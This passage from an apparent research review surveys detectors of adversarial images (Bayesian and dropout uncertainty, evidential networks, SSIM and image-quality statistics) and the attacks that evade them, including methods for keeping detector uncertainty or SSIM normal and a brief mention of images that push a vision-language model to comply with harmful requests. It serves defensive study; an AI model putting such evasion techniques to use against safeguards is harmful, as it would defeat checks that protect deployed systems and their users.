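*probly* (2026), which describes software for measuring uncertainty, calls $u$ the vacuity. With six classes and no evidence, $S = 6$, every class has a probability of 1/6 and $u = 1$. With 54 units of evidence for one class, its probability is 0.92 and $u = 0.1$. If the 54 units are split equally between two classes, each has a probability of 0.47, but $u$ is still 0.1. The vacuity thus separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, much as mutual information separates disagreement from ambiguity.

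AEGIS (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses an evidential network as the last of three stages. A first network, trained on adversarial examples, sorts images into clean ones and five kinds of attack. The system then makes ten altered copies of the image, using changes such as flips, blur and JPEG compression, and runs the classifier on each. It summarises how stable the labels, features and probabilities are in five numbers, which the evidential network turns into a verdict and an uncertainty. This uncertainty is therefore about how to interpret the five numbers, whereas Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty about the image classifier's weights.

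On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD and 91.0% for adversarial patches, which change one small area of the image a lot. It was 89.4% for attacks that alter properties such as texture and 88.3% for rotations and other geometric changes. It fell to 86.5% for a combination of PGD and geometric changes that was absent from training. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

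Replacing the evidential network with a softmax one lowered the overall AUROC from 92.1% to 85.8%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. This result is weaker evidence for evidential learning than it would otherwise be, because the training procedure is puzzling. Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained the evidential network on clean images only, yet it sorts images into six categories, five of them attacks. Training on only one category gives a network no basis for telling the other five apart.

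Some researchers also doubt that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Dropout and ensembles derive it from disagreement between networks, while an evidential network learns from its training objective how much evidence to output. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that the objective can fix the total amount of uncertainty, so the values are meaningful only relative to one another. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that these methods measure uncertainty poorly even when they work in practice.

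A relative measure might be enough for a detector, which only has to rank images. A more serious problem is that evidential networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes. The holes in Smith and Gal's maps were the same kind of failure.

An attack can also create evidence for the wrong class. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes standard attacks that change an evidential network's prediction while leaving the network certain enough for the system to accept the answer. Its remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples so that attacked images have higher entropy and the system rejects more of them. This gives up one of the main advantages of Bayesian scores, which is that the defender can compute them without having seen an attack.

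## Bayesian detectors under stronger attacks

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner tested dropout uncertainty against an attacker who knows about it. They tested it without the kernel density score that Feinman and colleagues had combined it with. Their version ran each image through the network 30 times and flagged the image if the softmax variance, summed over the classes, was above 0.02.

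On MNIST, the Bayesian detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. Carlini and Wagner then tested it with their own attack, which did not take the detector into account. The detector caught 75% of these adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Evading the dropout detector took two attempts. The first added the detector's uncertainty to the attack's objective, which had worked against other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The search was at fault, because the uncertainty depends on class probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, and no fixed weighting could balance it against the size of the perturbation.

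The second attack searched for images that many randomly thinned versions of the network all give the same wrong label. When the versions agree, the variance is small, so the attack doesn't need to target the variance directly. It succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ size of the changes rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a change of that size moves each value by about 5/255, less than the usual budget of 8/255.

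### Why randomisation still looked promising

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The attacker cannot know which units dropout will turn off when the detector runs, so the adversarial example has to fool versions of the network the attacker has never seen. This is much like attacking a model without any access to it.

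Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another, a property called transferability, but making them transfer reliably takes larger changes. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed about four times as much distortion as ordinary ones, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. On MNIST, dropout had removed most of the advantage of knowing the network's parameters. An attacker who had only a similar network, trained on different data, also reached 98% success, with changes 15% larger than those of the attacker who knew everything.

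Carlini and Wagner added that a randomised detector might work if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring. Bayesian detection depends on the same condition, because it assumes that different networks make different mistakes.

### Adversarial examples with normal uncertainty

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for adversarial examples that a model would mislabel with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had on the original input. The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for an easy search, so they searched on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies smoothly. This Bayesian model bases its predictions on how similar an input is to the training examples.

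The search succeeded on every input, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change to the inputs. For the model distinguishing 3s from 8s, the average change per feature was 0.029 without the uncertainty requirement and 0.030 with it. For 1s and 9s, it was 0.053 in both cases.

Many of these adversarial examples also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which often mislabelled them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When Grosse and colleagues instead tested Carlini-Wagner examples made on an ordinary network, the Bayesian network was generally uncertain about the ones it got wrong. The low-uncertainty examples had the opposite effect, so two quite different Bayesian models must have learned to be uncertain about similar inputs.

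The experiments were small, with two classes per task and a Gaussian process optimised on 750 examples. The researchers showed the neural network's uncertainty as histograms and gave no detection rates. The results show that a confident mistake can carry over between Bayesian models, but not how often a working detector would miss one.

### Four kinds of Bayesian network

The most thorough test of Bayesian detectors is *Attacking Bayes*, in which Feng and colleagues compared four ways of approximating the posterior:

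- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a network with about 100,000 weights.
- Monte Carlo dropout.
- Parameter-space variational inference, which gives each weight its own bell curve.
- Function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights.

They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. They scored inputs by predictive entropy because they found no advantage in isolating the epistemic part. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample networks from its posterior.

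Half of the test images were benign and half adversarial. The system rejected the most uncertain images, and Feng and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over every rejection rate from 0% to 99% to get the average selective accuracy. They calculated that if the classifier is right about every benign image and wrong about every adversarial one, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the benign images first scores 12.5%.

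The two extremes are slightly off because they are calculated as if accuracy changed linearly with the share of images rejected. If a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, all of them adversarial, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. Averaging this curve gives an ideal of 84.7%, and the same correction raises the floor to 15.3%.

These results are for the small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. PGD targets only the classifier's accuracy, while PGD+ uses the second half of its steps to lower the uncertainty.

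| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Parameter-space | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
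| Fashion-MNIST | Parameter-space | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Ten of the eleven detectors did worse than random rejection against ordinary PGD, which is not designed to evade the detector. They mostly rejected benign images and kept adversarial ones. PGD+ lowered the score further in nine cases, but usually the detector had already failed against PGD.

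The FGSM results look much better, partly because the attack often failed. The function-space network on MNIST scored 88.5%, above the supposed ideal, because it still classified 41.9% of the FGSM images correctly. The score combines the classifier's accuracy with the detector's, so it is hard to interpret when the attack is weak. PGD reduced accuracy to at most 7% on all of these networks, so the PGD results mostly reflect detection.

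### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST

Feng and colleagues wrote that all the methods failed and scored near the floor. That claim is too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, where it scored 63.2% against PGD and 60.2% against PGD+, both better than chance. On Fashion-MNIST it was slightly worse than chance but still well ahead of the other methods.

One explanation is that a better approximation of the posterior includes a wider variety of networks, which are harder to fool in the same way, as Smith and Gal had predicted. Another is that the attack was too weak. It used 10 networks from the posterior at each step, while the final evaluation averaged over 100. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more because the attack had already broken the classifier, but evading the uncertainty score is a separate task and might have needed more networks.

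The details of this network are also unclear, because the appendix reports about 96% accuracy after training on 10,000 MNIST images, while the main results list 99.26%. Nobody knows how a larger network would do, since running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on one would take a supercomputer. For now, the small network is a modest exception on the easiest dataset. The paper also gives no true positive rate for it at a strict threshold.

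### Why a confident mistake looks safe

Like the version of BIM that continued past the decision boundary, PGD keeps perturbing the image after the predicted label has changed, and most of the probability usually ends up on one wrong class. If the average prediction gives that class 99% and there are ten classes, the predictive entropy is at most 0.078, even if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other nine. A benign image that the network labels correctly with 95% probability has an entropy of at least 0.199, so a detector that rejects high entropy would reject the benign image before the adversarial one.

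Averaging over many networks doesn't prevent this, because the attacker targets the average. The attacker looks for a change that makes most of the networks wrong in the same way, and such changes often exist because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Two results for dropout on CIFAR-10 appear to conflict. Carlini and Wagner's detector caught 95% of adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, while Feng and colleagues' scored far below chance against PGD, though neither attack was designed to evade the detector. The main reason is probably that the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop near the decision boundary, where the randomly thinned networks disagree, while PGD uses the whole perturbation budget. The two teams also used different uncertainty measures.

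### Errors in Smith and Gal's code

Feng and colleagues also found three errors in the code behind Smith and Gal's experiment on cats and dogs, in which mutual information had detected BIM with an AUROC of about 73%.

The first was in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations by their average and spread. During training these statistics come from the current batch of images, but at test time the network should use fixed values stored earlier. Smith and Gal left the network in training mode and evaluated the clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate groups. Each image's score could therefore depend on the other images in its group, information that a per-input detector would not have.

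The second error spoiled the noisy images, which counted as benign. The pixel values ran from 0 to 255 before centring, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1 after adding the noise. Nearly every value became 0 or 1, so the noisy images all looked much alike, and their epistemic uncertainty was very low. The detector's apparent success at accepting noisy photographs therefore came from images with hardly any content. This may also explain why benign images in the original results seemed to have high predictive entropy but low mutual information. A network could easily give such an image the same high-entropy prediction on every pass.

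The third error weakened the attack. The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software was written for raw class scores and applied softmax again. For two classes, a second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. This reduces a very confident prediction to a mild preference, which makes the attack's gradients less useful. Feng and colleagues found this "double softmax" in all the earlier work whose code they examined.

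With the errors corrected, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, so the detector did no better than random rejection. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. A stronger attack, which started from adversarial examples made with dropout switched off, cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUROC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the original 73%.

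Based on these mistakes, they advise other researchers evaluating a model to keep its normalisation layers fixed but leave dropout on, attack the average prediction, and check that the gradients have not vanished. If the model survives, researchers should increase the perturbation budget, because an attack that fails even with a very large perturbation is probably broken.

### The theoretical case for Bayesian robustness

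The best argument on the other side comes from Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. It predates *Attacking Bayes*, and it concerns whether a Bayesian network classifies attacked images correctly, not whether it detects them. They proved that, for an infinitely wide Bayesian network whose data lie on a flat subspace,

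$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\mid D}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x,\omega)\big] = 0,$$

where $\nabla_x^{\perp}$ is the gradient perpendicular to the data. Each network drawn from the posterior may have a steep slope in that direction, but the slopes cancel on average. An attack that follows the average gradient then has no direction off the data to follow.

The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities $K(x,x_i)$ between the input and each training example. In the simplest case, the similarity depends only on the dot product, $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$, and its slope in a direction $v$ is $g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$. If $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace that contains all the data, $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training example, so every term in the slope of the average prediction is zero.

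Bortolussi and colleagues remark that, although the average slope vanishes, the variance of the slopes generally does not. This matters more for detection, because different networks should then disagree about an image that has moved off the subspace, and a Bayesian detector needs that disagreement. If real networks behaved like this, uncertainty would be a good detection score for attacks that leave the data manifold.

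The theorem's conditions probably don't hold in practice. Real networks are finite, natural images do not lie on a flat subspace, and the theorem requires the true posterior, not an approximation. Bortolussi and colleagues expected some protection to remain despite these differences, but they also noted that attackers had easily fooled earlier detectors based on uncertainty.

Their experiments on MNIST, some of which had appeared in an earlier paper, seemed to support the theory. But when Feng and colleagues rechecked the code, they found that very large class scores had caused numerical problems and made many of the gradients zero. The attack had also averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of attacking the average prediction. Correcting these errors and the double softmax changed the classifier's accuracy under attack enormously:

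| Inference method and attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Parameter-space, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Parameter-space, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theorem, only that it explains how real networks behave.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

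Some recent papers still recommend dropout uncertainty based on tests against attacks not designed to evade it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that a landmine classifier's uncertainty about an image rose from 0.222 to as much as 0.555 under attack. But the classifier was also fairly uncertain about some clean images that it labelled correctly, and a few examples cannot show whether any threshold would separate clean images from attacked ones. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that a facial-attribute classifier's uncertainty rose sharply under FGSM, BIM and PGD, and called the uncertainty reliable enough to flag unusual inputs. In both cases, the rise could disappear under an attack that pushes the input further past the decision boundary.

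*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists earlier objections to the method itself: that dropout may not be Bayesian, that its uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the dropout settings, and that these estimates compare poorly with true posteriors.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked the uncertainty directly. They trained a small variational network on MNIST and used predictive entropy to distinguish digits from pictures of letters, which the network had never seen. Without an attack, the letters had higher entropy. Changing the digits by an $L_2$ size of 0.5 raised their entropy enough to make the score almost useless. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes of the same size nearly erased the difference.

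Because raising uncertainty is easier, an attacker may be able to disrupt a system by causing false alarms. Slightly altering harmless images can be enough to make the detector reject them, even if the classifier isn't fooled. The usual tests don't measure this attack because they count only adversarial examples that change the label.

Evidential networks may not solve this problem. Boughdiri and colleagues cite studies in which evidential learning improved detection of adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, but Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on networks of this general type that undermined both their accuracy and their ability to recognise unfamiliar data.

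In a second paper, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tried to make Bayesian networks more robust by training them on a distribution of possible attacks. On MNIST, with an $L_2$ budget of 2, PGD reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. A network trained on a mixture of attacks had 97% accuracy on clean digits and 70% under PGD. Ordinary adversarial training, which used a single kind of attack, gave only 14% accuracy under PGD.

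They also tested whether the uncertainty was still useful when the attacker targeted it. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, then raised the entropy of the digits while making the network mislabel them, and lowered the entropy of the clothing. After they discarded the more uncertain half of the images, the network trained on mixed attacks and one trained partly on attacks generated by a second neural network were more accurate on the rest than two methods that try to infer the original image, at every attack strength they tried. So Bayesian uncertainty can become harder to manipulate, but the improvement came from training on attacks, and the image tests covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

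## Structural similarity and image-quality statistics

Engineers developed image-quality statistics to judge how much compression, blur or noise has degraded a picture. An adversarial perturbation is also a kind of noise, so the same statistics might reveal it. Most of them can be computed from the pixels without a neural network. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure. A per-input detector has only one image, so it needs a second one for comparison before it can use SSIM.

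### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues designed SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) because the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, is a poor guide to how bad an image looks. They altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. Shifting the brightness of the whole picture gave an SSIM of 0.99, while heavy JPEG compression gave 0.69.

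The calculation starts with a small window at the same position in both images, $x$ and $x'$. Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the average pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ their variances, and $\text{cov}$ their covariance. The brightness, contrast and structure terms are

$$l = \frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma\sigma'+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{cov}+C_3}{\sigma\sigma'+C_3}.$$

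SSIM is their product. With $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure terms merge:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\text{cov}+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}.$$

The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is almost black or almost flat. Wang and colleagues set $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values. They called these choices somewhat arbitrary but found that the results hardly depended on them. For $L = 255$, $C_1$ is about 6.5 and $C_2$ about 58.5.

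The window is 11 by 11 pixels and gives the most weight to pixels near its centre, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. It slides across the image one pixel at a time, and the average over all positions is the SSIM of the whole image. On 344 compressed photographs, this average predicted people's quality ratings better than the three other measures in the comparison.

### Smooth and textured patches

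Suppose an attacker adds noise with a variance of 64 to a patch, without changing its average brightness. FGSM with the common budget of 8/255 makes a change of this size, since it moves every pixel by 8 and $8^2 = 64$. If the noise is uncorrelated with the image, the brightness term is 1, the covariance equals the variance of the original patch, and the variance of the altered patch is 64 higher. For a nearly flat patch with a variance of 10, such as clear sky,

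$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\times10+58.5}{10+74+58.5} \approx 0.55.$$

For a textured patch with a variance of 2,000, such as gravel,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\times2000+58.5}{2000+2064+58.5} \approx 0.98.$$

The noise and the mean squared error are the same in both patches. The difference comes from the denominator, as an equivalent form of the second factor shows. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

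$$1-\frac{\text{variance of }(x'-x)}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}.$$

SSIM divides the size of the change by the variance already in the patch. This matches human vision fairly well, because people notice grain in a clear sky much sooner than in gravel.

Raising every pixel in a patch by 8 also gives a mean squared error of 64, but it changes only the brightness term of SSIM because the variances and the covariance stay the same. The resulting SSIM is 0.998 for a patch with an average value of 128, but 0.68 for a very dark patch with an average of 5. SSIM is therefore most sensitive to fine noise in smooth areas and to brightness changes in dark ones.

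### The missing original

Wang and colleagues distinguish full-reference measures, which need the undistorted image, from no-reference measures, which don't. SSIM is a full-reference measure, and for an adversarial example the natural reference is the unaltered original. A deployed detector never has access to that original. If it did, the system could classify the original instead.

The SSIM between an original image and its adversarial version measures how visible an attack is but does not detect the attack. Many researchers use it only in this way. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes attacks that lowered the AUROC of detectors of AI-generated images below 50%, while the SSIM between the original and attacked images stayed around 0.96. *DASH* (2025) uses SSIM to limit how far an attack may alter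 an image, and *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) uses it to limit the damage to deliberately corrupted training images.

Some papers nevertheless present comparison with the original image as detection. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) studies adversarial patches on photographs of faces. Its forensic procedure converts the original and patched photographs to greyscale and computes four perceptual hashes of each, which are short codes that change little when an image changes little. It reports a patch if any pair of hashes differs in more than five places, or if another check, such as SSIM, finds a difference. Because the procedure needs the original photograph, an investigator with an archived copy could use it, but a face-recognition system at a border gate could not.

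Even when the original image is available for comparison, the average SSIM can stay high despite a large local change. The patches in this study measured 50 by 50 pixels on photographs of 178 by 218, about 6% of the area. If the SSIM under a patch fell to zero and the rest of the photograph stayed the same, the average would still be about 0.94. Sayyafzadeh and colleagues reported values of about 0.95.

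There is little evidence on SSIM as a detector that works without the original image. The best-documented example is a small factory study from 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses SSIM to measure attacks or assumes that the original is available.

### Substitutes for the original

The reference image can be one that the same user submitted earlier. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) describes a system that compares each new image with all previous ones, and lists SSIM among the suitable measures. The system detected 99.5% of attacks still in progress but, like other stateful detectors, could not detect an adversarial example that the attacker had finished elsewhere.

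A detector can also make a reference from the input itself by smoothing or compressing it. Most such methods compare the classifier's predictions for the two versions, not the images themselves. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) summarises one of them, feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours or smooths the image and flags the input if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. VisionGuard, from *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2020), does much the same with light compression.

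*Decamouflage* (2020) applies SSIM to an image and its filtered copy to detect a different kind of attack, called image scaling. This attack hides a second picture in a large image, where it appears only when the system shrinks the image for the classifier. With the threshold set so that 1% of 1,000 benign images fell below it, the detector flagged 99.4% of the attack images and 1.0% of benign ones.

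This success probably doesn't carry over to small perturbations. A scaling attack changes scattered pixels by large amounts, and filtering removes them, so the filtered copy looks very different from the input. Suppose instead that a smoothing filter removes all of an 8/255 perturbation from the textured patch, but also a fifth of the patch's own variance. The SSIM between the patch and its smoothed copy is then 0.89 without the attack and 0.88 with it, a difference far smaller than the normal variation between photographs. In the flat patch, if the filter removes only the perturbation, the attack lowers the SSIM from 1 to 0.55. That would be easy to detect, but ordinary camera noise of the same size would give the same score.

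A third option is to reconstruct the input with an autoencoder or a diffusion model trained on benign images, and use the reconstruction as the reference.

### A white reference image

The simplest substitute is a single fixed image. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) compared every input with a plain white image. They worked with a Philips factory in the Netherlands that uses cameras to inspect its products. Their 1,194 images showed the decorative part of a shaver, some attacked with PGD and the others unaltered.

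With a white reference, the formula loses its comparison of structure. White has no variance and no covariance with anything, so the structure term is always 1, and SSIM becomes

$$\frac{510\mu+C_1}{\mu^2+255^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2}{\sigma^2+C_2}.$$

The score depends only on the average and variance of each window of the input, so it is a no-reference measure of how bright and smooth an image is. Noise with a variance of 64 lowers the second factor from 0.85 to 0.44 in the flat patch, but only from 0.0284 to 0.0276 in the textured one. The method therefore suits a factory, where every photograph shows the same part under similar lighting and the benign scores should vary little.

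Rožanec and colleagues grouped the scores with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. To count a region as dense, they required at least ten images within a distance of 0.3. DBSCAN found two groups, which matched the attacked and unaltered images with at most one error. The result was as good for the whole photograph as for two narrower crops. DBSCAN did much worse with features from a pretrained ResNet or with histograms of grey levels, leaving hundreds of images outside any group.

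The near-perfect result is weaker than it looks, because Rožanec and colleagues tested only one product and one attack, and they acknowledged that the changes were obvious to the human eye. Unless they rescaled the scores before clustering, the two groups' scores must have been at least roughly 0.3 apart, a very large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether SSIM could detect attacks that make subtler changes. They also clustered all the images at once, so to judge a single new image, a factory would have to keep the groups, decide which of them is benign and check which one the new score falls into.

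The results are also inconsistent. K-means, another clustering algorithm, separated the images perfectly using SSIM alone, but logistic regression and a set of decision trees, both trained with the correct labels, had AUROCs within about one percentage point of chance. These results can't all be right if each image has a single SSIM score, because a threshold on that score would then separate the two k-means groups, and logistic regression should easily have found it. Rožanec and colleagues did not explain the conflict.

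### Quality scores that need no reference

Other researchers started from image-quality measures that need no reference image. *Using image quality metrics to identify adversarial imagery for deep learning networks* (Harguess, Miclat and Raheema, 2017) proposes using them to find both adversarial images and photographs too poor to classify reliably. *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features* (Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk, 2018) combines ten such features into a detector and reports promising results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for several attacks and for other kinds of added noise.

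A test on ImageNet suggests that a single quality score is not enough to detect adversarial examples. Feng and Cai (2020), in *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment*, used a neural network to predict human ratings of image quality on a scale from 0 to 1. They attacked a ResNet with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The average predicted rating fell from 0.454 to 0.383, but benign ratings had a standard deviation of 0.106, so the two groups overlapped heavily. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 4.2% of the attacked images and 2.4% of the ImageNet validation images.

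The attacks failed on 55.4% of the images, which the classifier still labelled correctly. The classifier's accuracy on the images that passed the check implies that the threshold flagged only about 2.6% of the successful attacks, almost the same as the threshold's false positive rate.

Feng and Cai then gave a second classifier the quality score and the ResNet's five highest class probabilities. This classifier flagged 66% of the attacked images and 8.6% of the benign ones. The same calculation gives a detection rate of about 89% for successful attacks. Much of the improvement probably came from the probabilities, because the ResNet's median confidence was 0.93 on benign images and 0.45 on attacked ones. An attack that continues past the decision boundary would remove that difference.

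Quality scores also flag images that are poor but not adversarial. The combined detector rejected 66% of images with harmless blur, noise or compression. Feng and Cai wanted this because the classifier makes more mistakes on such images. But their figures imply that the detector also rejected about 45% of the distorted images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which would mean many false alarms for a camera with a dirty lens.

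### Natural scene statistics

Natural scene statistics are regularities that most photographs share, whatever they show. The version that Kherchouche and colleagues used starts by rescaling each pixel value $I(i,j)$ with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 7 by 7 window around it:

$$\hat I(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In an unaltered photograph, the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve. Blur, compression and noise change the shape of that curve, and Kherchouche and colleagues expected adversarial perturbations to do the same.

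The detector summarises each image in 18 numbers. Two describe the width and shape of the distribution of rescaled pixel values. The other 16 describe the products of neighbouring rescaled values, four for each direction (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals).

The products matter because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, while noise is often independent from pixel to pixel. Suppose neighbouring values in a patch have a correlation of 0.5 after the local average is subtracted. Independent noise with a variance of 64 lowers the correlation to 0.07 in the flat patch, but only to 0.48 in the textured one. Like SSIM, these statistics change most when noise falls in smooth areas.

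Kherchouche and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier for small sets of features, on 1,000 benign images and 1,000 PGD examples from each dataset. The detector caught all the FGSM and PGD examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with false positive rates between 1.9% and 2.3%. It also caught all the Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on Tiny-ImageNet, although PGD was the only attack in its training data.

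However, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at high confidence settings, which require larger changes than the minimum needed to fool a classifier. Their benign images also had no added noise. The high detection rates could therefore be partly due to recognising noise of any kind.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with 51 features. Nine describe how an image's variation divides between coarse and fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of its edges, and two describe its edge density and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a set of normal images. When trained and tested on the same attack, a set of decision trees was at least 99.5% accurate for FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images based on ImageNet.

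Accuracy fell when the decision trees were tested on an attack they had not been trained on, although the AUROC stayed high. After training on Carlini-Wagner examples, they were 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet, with an AUROC of 99.3%. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 96% at that AUROC. The scores still separated the images well, but the threshold learned from one attack was wrong for the other.

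Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker could change the image without limit, but 86.8% with a budget of 16/255, which is still twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that keep structural similarity high

An attacker has the original image and can use SSIM to keep the altered version close to it. Hameed and György replaced the usual limit on the size of the perturbation with a limit on the loss of SSIM. In one example, two altered versions of a handwritten 3 both fooled the classifier. Their $L_2$ changes were 2.69 and 2.67, and their $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ changes were also almost equal. The version from a standard attack had an SSIM of 0.39 and was nearly unrecognisable, while the version made under the SSIM limit had an SSIM of 0.58 and was still clearly a 3.

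They tested the attack on classifiers that had been trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on only 7% of images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all of them. More than 80% of its attempts succeeded with an SSIM of at least 0.8. On CIFAR-10, with no minimum SSIM, it fooled three such classifiers every time. Against the strongest of the three, only 0.65% of the successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, the level at which Hameed and György could generally still recognise the object.

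Hameed and György could see some of the adversarial changes even in CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM above 0.95. They suggested that averaging over the three colour channels raises SSIM for colour images.

Clements and Lao, in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, instead controlled where an attack places its changes. They compared ordinary PGD with three rules for steering the changes, on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks:

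| Rule for placing the changes | Average SSIM | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 0.885 | 0.024 |
| Keep pixels within their brightness group | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| Protect areas where SSIM would fall | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| Protect areas with low variance | 0.980 | 0.014 |

The rule based on variance gave a higher SSIM than the rule based on SSIM, which makes sense because SSIM depends strongly on local variance. Part of the gain came from smaller changes. Compared with ordinary PGD, the squared error fell by a factor of about three and the loss of SSIM by nearly six, so the placement of the changes probably accounts for the remaining factor of two. In ratings by 86 people, all three rules also produced better-looking images than ordinary PGD.

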